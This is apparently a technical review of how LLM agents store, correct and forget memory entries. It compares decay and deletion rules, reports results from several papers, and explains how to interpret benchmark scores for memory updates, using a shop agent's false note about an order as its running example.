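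Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to access to the old runs, but the agents given only lessons also weren't told to check them. WikiTrace did better even in attempts where its agent opened no old runs. In those attempts the agent reported using fewer lessons, so the instruction may have made it more selective. Opening old runs still seems to help when something has gone wrong. WikiTrace's lead was 10.4 points when the agent opened a run after a problem or a doubt, and 3.7 points when it opened one without either.

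Because WikiTrace's memory stayed fixed during these tests, a wrong lesson remained for the next agent to read even after one agent recognized the error and corrected its own plan. Agents also can't learn from old runs that the world has since changed. According to *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), a trajectory alone can't establish that a lesson is correct, general or current, so the paper's system tests lessons against the environment before storing them. Testing them improved results with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and reduced repeated interaction with the environment later.

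## Letting old entries fade or deleting them

The repairs described so far start when an agent or a person notices that an entry is wrong. Software can drop entries without anyone identifying which ones are false, but this doesn't by itself make a store more accurate. If 10 of 100 entries are false and the software deletes half the store at random, about 5 of the remaining 50 will be false, which is still 10%.

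Suppose the software deletes a fraction *d*(false) of the false entries and a fraction *d*(true) of the true ones. The false share *f* then becomes

*f* (1 − *d*(false)) / [*f* (1 − *d*(false)) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *d*(true))]

Deleting entries lowers the false share of memory only if it removes a larger percentage of the false entries than of the true ones. If 10% of entries are false, deleting 80% of the false entries and 40% of the true ones reduces the false share to about 4%. Swapping the two deletion rates raises it to 25%.

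### Four rules for forgetting

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey from 2025, sorts forgetting by the survey's three criteria: when the agent wrote an entry, how often it retrieves the entry, and how important the entry seems. In practice, developers choose among four rules:

- Decay by age lowers an entry's weight as time passes after the agent writes it.
- Decay since last use restarts the clock each time the agent retrieves the entry.
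- A size limit deletes entries only when the store is full. It needs a second rule to choose them, and *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) describes two common ones: delete the oldest entry, or delete the one that has gone unused longest.
- Deletion by recorded usefulness tracks how well tasks went when the agent had the entry in view.

Decay by age is suited to removing stale entries, since prices and stock counts tend to go out of date. It does little against false entries, because a false note that "order 14 has arrived" fades no faster than a correct phone number written the same morning. Only the last rule uses evidence of whether an entry helps.

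### MemoryBank's forgetting curve

Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, borrowed a formula from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who found that people forget most of what they learn within the first hours or days:

*R* = exp(−*t*/*S*)

*R* is the entry's retention, *t* is the time since the agent last recalled it, and *S* is its strength, which starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to *S* and resets *t* to zero.

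Take the shop agent's false note about its stocking helper and the correction to it, both written on day 30. Suppose the agent recalls the false note once a day from day 31 to day 34 and never recalls the correction. With *t* in days, retention on day 37 is

false note: exp(−3/5) ≈ 0.55

correction: exp(−7/1) ≈ 0.0009

If the software deleted everything below 0.1, the correction would be gone by day 33. The false note would stay until day 46 even if the agent never read it again.

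The rule therefore removes errors the agent doesn't use, which do little harm, and protects those it does use. The recency score in *Generative Agents* has a similar bias, but it leaves the correction in the store. Zhong and colleagues designed their rule to make a companion chatbot seem more natural, not to remove errors, and call it exploratory and highly simplified.

Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, use a gentler decay curve that counts conversation turns. An ordinary fact leaves the working store after 46 turns if the agent never retrieves it, after about 84 if the agent has retrieved it four times (calculated from their formula), and after 206 if it has done so ten times. The fact then moves to an archive that the software also searches, so the software can still find a correction that the agent has never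 retrieved.

Their system answered 71.4% of questions correctly in four standard categories, against 64.6% for a plain search of the conversation. The ranking ignores the decayed weights by default, so this gain isn't evidence that decay helps. They also had to keep their 1,985 test questions from changing the store, because every retrieval strengthens the facts it returns. Someone auditing such a store could therefore keep a false entry in memory longer just by searching for it.

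### Agents that repeat similar cases

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of what to add to an agent's memory and what to delete. It tests three agents based on GPT-4o mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records (2,392 tasks), one plans a car's path (2,000), and one identifies attacks on a computer network (1,200). Each agent stores past tasks with the solutions it produced, and retrieves one to four similar cases for each new task.

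Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following. It helps when the stored solution is right, but a wrong one leads to another wrong solution, which the agent may then store too.

To measure this spread of errors, researchers gave the driving agent the same retrieved cases with the correct paths filled in. The agent immediately did better than it had with the original cases. This gap in performance widened over the run when the agent stored everything, or everything that a language model approved, but closed when it stored only paths close to the correct one.

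The first table shows success rates (%) under four rules for adding records.

| Records added | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The agent did worse when it stored every new record than when it stored none. The last row represents a careful human reviewer, so it shows how well the agent could do with a nearly perfect check. But even a poor check can help. In the hospital tasks, more than half of the records the model approved must have been wrong (calculated from the published totals), yet the agent succeeded almost twice as often as it did with just its original 100 records. This may be because even code that gives a wrong answer shows the agent how to query the database.

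Xiong and colleagues then added two deletion rules. The first removed records that the agent had retrieved at most once, or not at all, in the last 200 or 300 tasks. The second removed records retrieved about five times or more with poor average results. The published formula deletes a record only if it meets both conditions, but the small number of records left suggests that meeting either one was enough. The second table gives success rates, with the final number of records in brackets.

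| Check and deletion rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer, no deletion | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |
| Known answer, little use | 39.0 (302) | 50.9 (467) | 61.8 (148) |
| Known answer, poor results | 42.7 (784) | 51.8 (846) | 67.7 (755) |
| Known answer, combined | 42.9 (248) | 49.8 (323) | 63.5 (82) |
| Model, no deletion | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
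| Model, little use | 30.3 (379) | 36.4 (426) | 59.6 (163) |
| Model, poor results | 32.0 (1,818) | 34.0 (1,019) | 53.1 (1,115) |
| Model, combined | 29.5 (377) | 35.6 (372) | 53.8 (160) |

Deleting little-used records shrank the stores by 60% to 85% and hardly changed success. There is no sign that it removes harmful records faster than useful ones.

Deleting records with poor results raised success by up to 4.3 points when the software could compare outcomes with known answers. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gain to removing records that were right for their own task but poor guides to others. For example, a shop's record of restocking on the expected date from a punctual supplier could mislead it when dealing with a late one. A shorter prompt can't explain the gain, because each agent retrieved the same number of records regardless of the size of its store. Removing false records can't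 explain much of it either, since the check against known answers had already kept most of them out.

When a model judged the results, the same rule lowered success in two of the three tasks, including a 7.6-point drop for network attacks. The rule would also work poorly for a shop agent that can't recognise a bad outcome. If the agent blames its helper for the failed restock, it may record the false note about order 14 as harmless.

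### Entries that never get a chance to be useful

Recorded usefulness also can't show whether an entry is worth keeping if the agent never retrieves it. *Causal Memory Policy* shows that an estimate near zero can mean either that an entry is useless or that the search never returned it. This affected 54% of the memories needed to answer questions in one benchmark and 67% in another. Usefulness was estimated by adding entries to the store and removing them at random, and deleting entries based on these estimates did no better than chance. A correction that the agent never retrieved would look worthless under this method.

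The paper's remedy reserves a few places in each prompt for randomly chosen entries. Given a random needed entry and a random unneeded one, the usual estimate ranks the needed one higher 54% of the time, and the new estimate 66%. But random entries take space from relevant ones, and an entry's usefulness for past questions didn't predict its usefulness for new ones.

Retrieved entries can also get credit they don't deserve. When a task succeeds, the software raises the score of every entry the agent had in view, including those that contributed nothing. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the memory-reward trap. For example, if the false note about order 14 is in view on a day of good sales, its score rises.

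### When new contents replace old ones

Yang and colleagues limit the harm by giving each task four slots, which hold the most efficient success, the first success after a failure, the failed run that has since scored highest, and the latest failure. A new run can replace the contents of a slot but can't add another slot.

Let γ be the chance that a correct slot becomes erroneous at one step, and λ the chance that an erroneous slot becomes correct. If *p* is the long-run share of erroneous slots, the share after one more step must be the same:

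*p* = (1 − λ)*p* + γ(1 − *p*)

so *p* = γ / (γ + λ)

Yang and colleagues treat γ as a maximum and λ as a minimum, so this is an upper limit on the share of erroneous slots. An error lasts at most 1/λ steps on average. If γ is 0.02 and λ is 0.18, at most 10% of slots are erroneous in the long run, and an error lasts at most about 5.6 steps on average. An append-only store never replaces false entries, so its share of them can fall only if enough true ones are added.

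The limit depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. Yang and colleagues say measuring them would require paired runs with and without an entry, or something equivalent. The model also assumes fixed limits on the two chances. If a false entry leads the agent to produce more bad runs, its replacement may also be wrong, so λ could be very small. Some slots also change less often than others. Each new failure replaces the last one, but the most efficient success could remain for the rest of the run.

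In a stress test, the researchers blanked the key content of 10% of the first round's entries and ran ten rounds. Blank entries made up 0.15% of the final store with RoMeRL and 1.02% with MemRL, a method that keeps adding records. If each round added a similar number of records, dilution alone would reduce the blanks from 10% of the first round to about 1% of the final store, which is close to MemRL's figure. RoMeRL's share was much lower, so replacement evidently removed many of the blanks. A plausible false entry might keep its slot much longer, because it is harder to outperform than a blank one.

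### Fewer errors or less text

Forgetting can improve answers by removing wrong information or by leaving the model less to read. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) comes closest to separating these two effects. Three models answered questions from about ten short statements each, some of them outdated. Removing the outdated statements, identified by perfect labels, raised accuracy by 18.6 to 23.0 points.

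Adding headings but keeping every statement made no clear difference in the two models tested, so the gain came from removing statements. Ten short statements are also too few for length to matter much. When Vinayaka cut the text to about 40 words, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 59.8% with the full text to 48.0%, because the cut often removed the current fact. A stronger control would have removed an equal number of irrelevant statements.

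The benefit of removing outdated statements depended on accurate labels. When about half the labels were wrong, removal lowered scores by about 18 points. Wrongly deleting current statements was also worse than wrongly keeping outdated ones. In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5, removal still gained 18.0 points over no removal when some outdated statements were wrongly kept. When current statements were wrongly deleted at the same error rate, the gain was only 4.7 points, too little to distinguish from zero. A developer who can't test the labels on realistic examples should therefore keep the statements.

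Other experiments trim what the model reads without changing the store. In *Memory Type Varies* (2026), this raised a score for word overlap with the right answer from 20.30 to 22.23 out of 100 on long conversations. The store still contained any errors it already had, so the gain probably came from removing distracting text. In *Speculate with Memory* (2026), filtering retrieved records barely changed accuracy on household tasks, which went from 40.0% to 40.4%. Its stores held only hundreds of records, so there may have been little clutter to remove.

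Chauhan, Revankar and colleagues (2026) report larger gains in *Let Them Sleep*, of 7.6 to 11.9 points over keeping everything, though one of their three settings was a simulation of software work. Their system periodically groups failed attempts, writes a rule from each group, and deletes the attempts. This removes bad examples, adds guidance and shrinks the store at once, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of these changes. In one conversation, the system deleted 43% of the store and finished 19.5 points below the baseline. Chauhan and colleagues had assumed that a memory involved in a failure had caused it, which isn't true when the task is simply hard.

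There is less evidence that decay helps on its own. In *Caching for the Future* (2026), switching decay off changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points, both on facts and on whether those facts were out of date. *FadeMem* (2026) reports better retrieval with 45% less storage, but its system also merges entries and resolves conflicts between them.

### Rare facts and leftover summaries

Forgetting also removes true entries that the agent rarely needs. In *ZenBrain* (2026), a plain Ebbinghaus forgetting curve made all 1,000 stored facts unretrievable by day 7. Scheduled reviews kept 84% of them retrievable at day 30. But a review that doesn't check an entry against its source preserves false entries just as well.

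Recent use is a poor guide to future need. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) compared deletion rules with an ideal one that used advance knowledge of which records the agent would need. In the tighter of two settings, the ideal rule scored 0.490, while deleting the oldest record or the least recently used one scored 0.396. Losing one detail can stop an agent. *Learning What Not to Forget* (Lia and Mazumder, 2026) gives the example of an access token issued at login, without which a later action fails.

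Safety constraints are especially vulnerable to decay. An owner's instruction never to order from a certain supplier may go unread for months because that supplier doesn't come up, and MemoryBank's curve would reduce its retention to almost nothing within a week. No experiment appears to have measured how often decay removes such instructions. Edogun and colleagues exempt core facts about the user from decay, and I would do the same for an owner's instructions. The exemption would also preserve instructions that were recorded incorrectly, so someone should review the exempt entries from time to time.

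Deleting an entry also leaves behind whatever the agent wrote from it, just as deleting a rule leaves behind whatever was derived from that rule. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting a stored record had no effect on leaks of its content, which remained in the agent's answer, summary, plan and cache. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an audit that found residue of 0.20 and 0.22 in two models when the software deleted the raw entries but kept summaries of their key facts.

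Removing the leftovers requires a record of which entries each item was derived from. With such a record, the system in *Forgetting Without Restarting* matched a full restart while recomputing 133 tokens instead of 1,235. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) applies the same idea to a store's summaries, cached outputs and skills. It withdraws those that depend on a deleted or corrected entry, then repairs them. For order 14, this would mean withdrawing both the claim about the unreliable helper and the note that led to it.

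## Reading benchmark scores for memory updates

A developer choosing a memory system can rarely plant errors in every candidate and trace them. The usual substitute is a published benchmark score, but a score for "knowledge updates" or "selective forgetting" can refer to quite different abilities. With order 14, an agent might need any of these:

- Accepting a correction. The owner writes that order 14 isn't here yet, and the agent changes its note.
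- Noticing a change. The agent has noted that order 14 is on its way. On day 31 the owner asks what to do with the empty crates from the delivery, and the agent has to work out that the goods have come.
- Finding its own mistake. The agent wrote "order 14 has arrived" on day 30 and nobody has objected, so it has to question the note itself when the restock fails.

An agent that accepts corrections well may still be bad at finding errors, because whoever corrects it has already found the error. The table shows what five benchmarks test.

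| Benchmark | Somebody states the new value | The agent must infer the change | The agent must find its own mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | No | No | No |
| LongMemEval | Yes, often in passing | No | No |
| FactConsolidation | Yes, in a numbered list | No | No |
| HaluMem | Yes | Not separately | No, but it tests whether the assistant's false remarks enter memory |
| STALE | No | Yes | No |

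The last column contains no real tests because the researchers prepared the conversations or fact lists in advance. The agent's errors don't change what it sees next, so it never gets a signal, such as a failed restock, that its memory may be wrong.

### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

LoCoMo consists of long conversations between people, with questions about single facts, combinations of facts, dates and common sense. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu et al., 2025) classifies it as having no memory updates. Such a test doesn't disadvantage an append-only store, so a high LoCoMo score is evidence only of recall.

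*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 500 questions on five abilities, including knowledge updates. A model playing the user reveals each fact indirectly, for example by asking for help with car insurance rather than announcing a new car. People then edit the conversations, and software mixes them with unrelated chats until the history reaches about 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens. One update question is "How many Korean restaurants have I tried?", and the right answer is the latest count, four. GPT-4o grades the answers, and its grades matched those of human experts more than 97% of the time.

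In August 2024, Wu and colleagues put 97 of the questions to two commercial assistants running GPT-4o, using short histories. ChatGPT answered 58% correctly and Coze 33%, compared with 92% when GPT-4o read the whole history. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chat went on, while Coze often failed to record what users mentioned indirectly. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that by May 2026, published scores for memory systems ranged from 68% to 85%, depending on the provider, model and benchmark version.

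Those are scores for the whole benchmark. Only 78 of the 500 questions are about knowledge updates, so a system could get all 78 wrong and still score 84%, close to the top of that range. A buyer who cares about updates should ask for the score on those questions.

### Update failures in longer conversations

*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) ran only the update questions, under two conditions. In one, the model had the relevant conversations in full. In the other, it read them one at a time, rewrote its notes after each, and answered from the notes alone. The notes could hold 300 characters, or about 50 words.

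| Model | Full conversations | Notes only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

Patel concludes that a stronger model doesn't close the gap. It did narrow it, though, from 27 points with GPT-4.1 to 15 with GPT-5.4.

The next test used 25 of the questions and GPT-4.1 mini. Lengthening the history from about two conversations to 48 cut accuracy from 68% (17 right answers) to 28% (7). To check whether the notes were too short for 48 conversations, Patel raised their limit to about 7,150 characters, but accuracy stayed at 28%. The larger notes changed the wording of all 25 answers, but four questions went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong.

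With 25 questions, this test could easily miss a modest benefit from longer notes. The extra conversations contained no further changes to the fact in question, so the result shows that updates get lost among unrelated material, but not what happens when the same fact changes many times. The result applies to agents that rewrite all their notes after every conversation, and a vector store might fail differently.

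Training helped a little. Patel, who works for a company that sells memory software, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on invented conversations in which facts changed. After a single training run, the model answered 13 of the 78 real update questions correctly, up from 7.

In both failures that Patel quotes, the agent had lost the fact altogether. In one, it answered that the user hadn't mentioned any Korean restaurants. In the other, GPT-5.4 was asked where Rachel had moved and replied that it had no information about her. There is no separate count of answers that gave an old value, so forgotten facts could account for most of the drop to 28%.

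### FactConsolidation and the newest statement

FactConsolidation is part of MemoryAgentBench, which Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) describe in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*. The agent reads a numbered list of facts, 6,000 to 262,000 tokens long, in chunks. Many facts appear twice, first in a true version and later in an invented one. The agent's instructions are to treat facts with larger numbers as newer and to rely on the newest version. Some questions require one fact, and others, such as where somebody's spouse died, require several linked facts. An answer counts as correct if it contains the expected text.

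In the paper's latest version, GPT-5 mini scored highest on the longest list, with 78% on single facts and 28% on linked ones. Mem0 scored 18% and 2%. Qin and Lu reported 30% for Mem0 on single facts at the same length, so the set-up around a memory system can change its score considerably.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, tested how much of the benchmark a simple program could solve without a language model. The program sorts statements by subject and relation, keeps the newest, and follows links between facts to reach an answer. It got 80.25% of all 800 questions right, and 88% and 36% on the longest list, ahead of GPT-5 mini. When it kept the oldest statements instead, it lost 526 of its 642 right answers, so the questions do depend on replacing old values, though answering them takes no judgement about which value to believe.

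The program also exposed 67 questions whose expected answers conflict with the benchmark's rule. One asks for the capital of the country where a footballer's sport began, which is India according to this list. Statement 158 gives New Delhi as the capital, and statement 341 gives Grosseto, an Italian town. The answer should be Grosseto under the rule, but the benchmark's expected answer is New Delhi.

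Such questions make up about a third of the linked questions on the longest list, so an agent that followed the instructions perfectly might score only about 66% there. But they explain only part of the low scores, since Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 4 of the 36 linked questions on that list that the program had solved.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also ran an agent that finds statements by keyword search and answers with GPT-4o mini. The search returned every statement the program had used for 496 of the 800 questions, but the agent answered only 262 of those 496 correctly.

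*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) points out that the benchmark tests whether a system can retrieve the new statement, but not whether it can remove the old one. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the shop agent will erase a customer's old address when the owner asks.

### How HaluMem separates the stages

The other benchmarks grade only the final answer. HaluMem also checks the store, using conversations with 20 simulated users and a list of the roughly 15,000 entries that a system ought to write. After each session it runs up to three tests:

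1. Extraction. The system returns the entries it wrote from that session, and GPT-4o compares them with the list. In one sample item, a user has come to like parrots after disliking them, but the system stores "dislikes parrots".
2. Updating. For each fact that changed, the test retrieves the ten closest entries and checks them for the new value. In another item, the assistant recalls that the user's health has improved to "good", and the user replies that it has worsened to "poor". The update fails if the store still has "good".
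3. Answering. The test retrieves 20 entries for each question, and GPT-4o writes an answer from them. A user called Barbara has just become a senior researcher, but the system gives her job title as lead research scientist.

The updating score uses three rates, each divided by the number of updates that the system should have made:

correct + wrong + missed = 100%

The table gives percentages from the version with about 160,000 tokens per user. Zep has no function for listing the entries from one session, so it has no extraction score.

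| System | Expected entries found | Updates correct | Updates wrong | Updates missed | Answers correct | Answers wrong | Answers missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 0.5 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 19.2 | 27.8 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 94.3 | 35.3 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
| MemOS | 74.1 | 62.1 | 0.4 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 16.4 | 1.2 | 82.5 | 54.1 | 22.2 | 23.7 |
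| Zep | – | 47.3 | 0.4 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 21.9 | 22.6 |

Zep made nearly three times as many correct updates as Supermemory, but the two answered questions almost equally well, probably because many of the questions didn't depend on an updated fact.

Chen and colleagues warn against reading the very low rates of wrong updates as reassuring. A system that never stored the old fact has nothing to update, so few cases reached the point where it could make a wrong change. The "missed" column also combines cases where the store still holds the old value with cases where it holds no value at all.

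A longer version of the benchmark adds irrelevant conversations until each history reaches a million tokens. On this version, Mem0 recorded 3.2% of the expected entries and made 1.5% of the updates, while MemOS's scores held steady at 81.9% and 65.3%. Mem0's updates therefore failed mainly because it had stopped recording most entries. Several of the benchmark's authors work for MemTensor, which develops MemOS.

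HaluMem also comes closest to testing false entries that the agent itself creates. In some sessions, the assistant mentions something false about the user, who doesn't respond to it, and the test checks whether the false remark ends up in memory. In the shorter version, MemOS kept out 44.9% of these remarks, Mem0 56.8% and Memobase 80.8%. Memobase did best partly because it stored so little useful information, and a system that stored nothing would score 100%. This score is therefore meaningful only alongside the share of expected entries found in memory.

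Later systems update far more reliably. *MemReader* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained to extract memories made 94.55% of updates correctly and missed 5.12%, although MemOS gave more correct answers. People who checked a sample of HaluMem's sessions judged 95.7% of the content correct, so scores in the mid-nineties are near the limit of what the benchmark can measure.

### STALE and changes that nobody announces

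STALE, published by Chao and colleagues in May 2026, tests whether an assistant notices, without being told, that an old entry no longer holds. Each of the 400 scenarios places an old statement and a later one that undermines it among unrelated chats of up to 150,000 tokens. In some scenarios both statements concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for an apartment in Portland. In others a change in one fact affects another, as when a user who cycles to work every day breaks a leg playing basketball.

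Three queries per scenario make 1,200 in all. With the broken leg, they are:

- A direct question: does the user still commute by bike?
- A false premise: since the user rides every day, can you create a maintenance plan?
- An ordinary request: can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The table averages the percentages for both kinds of scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 read the whole history. The other three are memory systems running GPT-4o mini, which scored 8.7% overall without a memory system.

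| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 10.3 | 0.5 | 14.3 | 8.3 |
| CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, scored 55.2% overall, but it did much better on direct questions than on requests with false premises. When asked directly, it usually answered that the user had stopped cycling, yet it often wrote the maintenance plan when asked for one. A shop owner who asks how much of order 14 has sold is also assuming that the order arrived, and such an agent might well answer as though it had.

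LightMem often retrieved the new evidence but still answered incorrectly. For direct questions, it retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but its answer was wrong in 56.1% of those cases. For questions with false premises, 99.0% of its answers were wrong despite the new evidence. The errors began when LightMem stored the new statement. The matching old entry was among the three closest existing entries 60.5% of the time, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old entries for an update.

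CUPMem, Chao and colleagues' own prototype, makes that decision for each new statement. It marks affected entries as current, outdated, replaced or unresolved, and looks for entries the change affects indirectly. This helped most with false premises. CUPMem scored higher overall than Gemini 3.1 Pro but still did much worse on ordinary requests, so it isn't the better choice for every job.

Some scenarios also require a bold inference. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland. The user could be on holiday, so it would be sensible for the assistant to ask before changing the address, even if it didn't get the mark.

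### Equal scores from different failures

Suppose two memory systems each answer 100 questions about supplier prices that have changed, and both get 80 right.

| Answer | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Current price | 80 | 80 |
| Old price | 20 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 20 |

A shop agent using System A would set some retail prices too low and lose money without noticing. With System B, it would have to look up 20 prices, which is inconvenient but easy. System A needs to retire old entries or filter them out of its search results, whereas System B needs to record more or keep the original messages.

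A score can include this difference by charging for old values. Patel defines one as

*r* = *r*(current) + λ · *r*(stale)

where *r*(current) is 1 if the answer gives the current value, *r*(stale) is −1 if it gives an old one, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ at 1, System A averages 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 and System B averages 0.80. The reported training run left the penalty out, because it rewarded only current values.

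*TASK Memory* (2026) counts both kinds of answer. With one method running on Llama-3.1-8B, 70.0% of answers about revised facts gave the current value and 13.3% gave the old one. When the software began marking old values as replaced, no answers gave the old value, but only 59.3% gave the current one. This result is worse by accuracy alone, but better by Patel's formula if λ is above about 0.8. In the other five combinations of model and method, marking old values raised accuracy.

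Lost facts can also be hard to spot, because an update may get the main value right and drop another detail. Deng and colleagues found a Mem0 update that deleted the record of where a user got a tennis racket. The entry still covered the racket, and the loss showed only when a later question asked where it came from.

### A checklist for judging a score

1. Who wrote the error? In LongMemEval and STALE, the old entry was true when the user supplied it, so the scores apply to stale entries. In FactConsolidation, the researchers wrote false statements and told the agent to accept them. Neither kind of score predicts how an agent will treat a false note that it wrote itself.

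2. Did the system rewrite its store between tests? STALE asks its memory systems all three queries with the same finished store, and FactConsolidation asks 100 questions after one reading of the list. An agent that compacts its notes every evening could pass today and lose the fact tonight. HaluMem's tests after each session are more informative here.

3. How many cycles did the agent go through? A cycle means reading the memory, acting on it and storing the result. In these benchmarks a wrong answer has no consequences for the next conversation, so errors can't feed on themselves. The number matters because memory can get worse after a promising start, as the written rules did in the science tasks.

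4. Is there a separate count of old values? HaluMem separates wrong answers from missing ones, but it puts old values and invented ones in the same group. If a vendor publishes only accuracy, a sample of 50 wrong answers would be enough for a rough count.

5. Who graded the answers? GPT-4o both wrote and graded the answers in HaluMem. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded STALE while also being one of the models tested, although it agreed with people 95.8% of the time. In Patel's tests of GPT-4.1 mini with short notes, a model acting as judge gave 63% and a program that matched text gave 57.7%. Text matching can be too generous as well, since an answer that names both the old and the new value contains the expected text.

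6. Did the developers tune the system on the test questions? Vinayaka revised the instructions for extracting facts after studying GPT-4o mini's failures on the same FactConsolidation questions that later produced the score. The paper labels the result a tuned diagnostic and doesn't present it as independent confirmation. Product announcements may be less forthcoming, so it is worth asking which questions the developers had seen.
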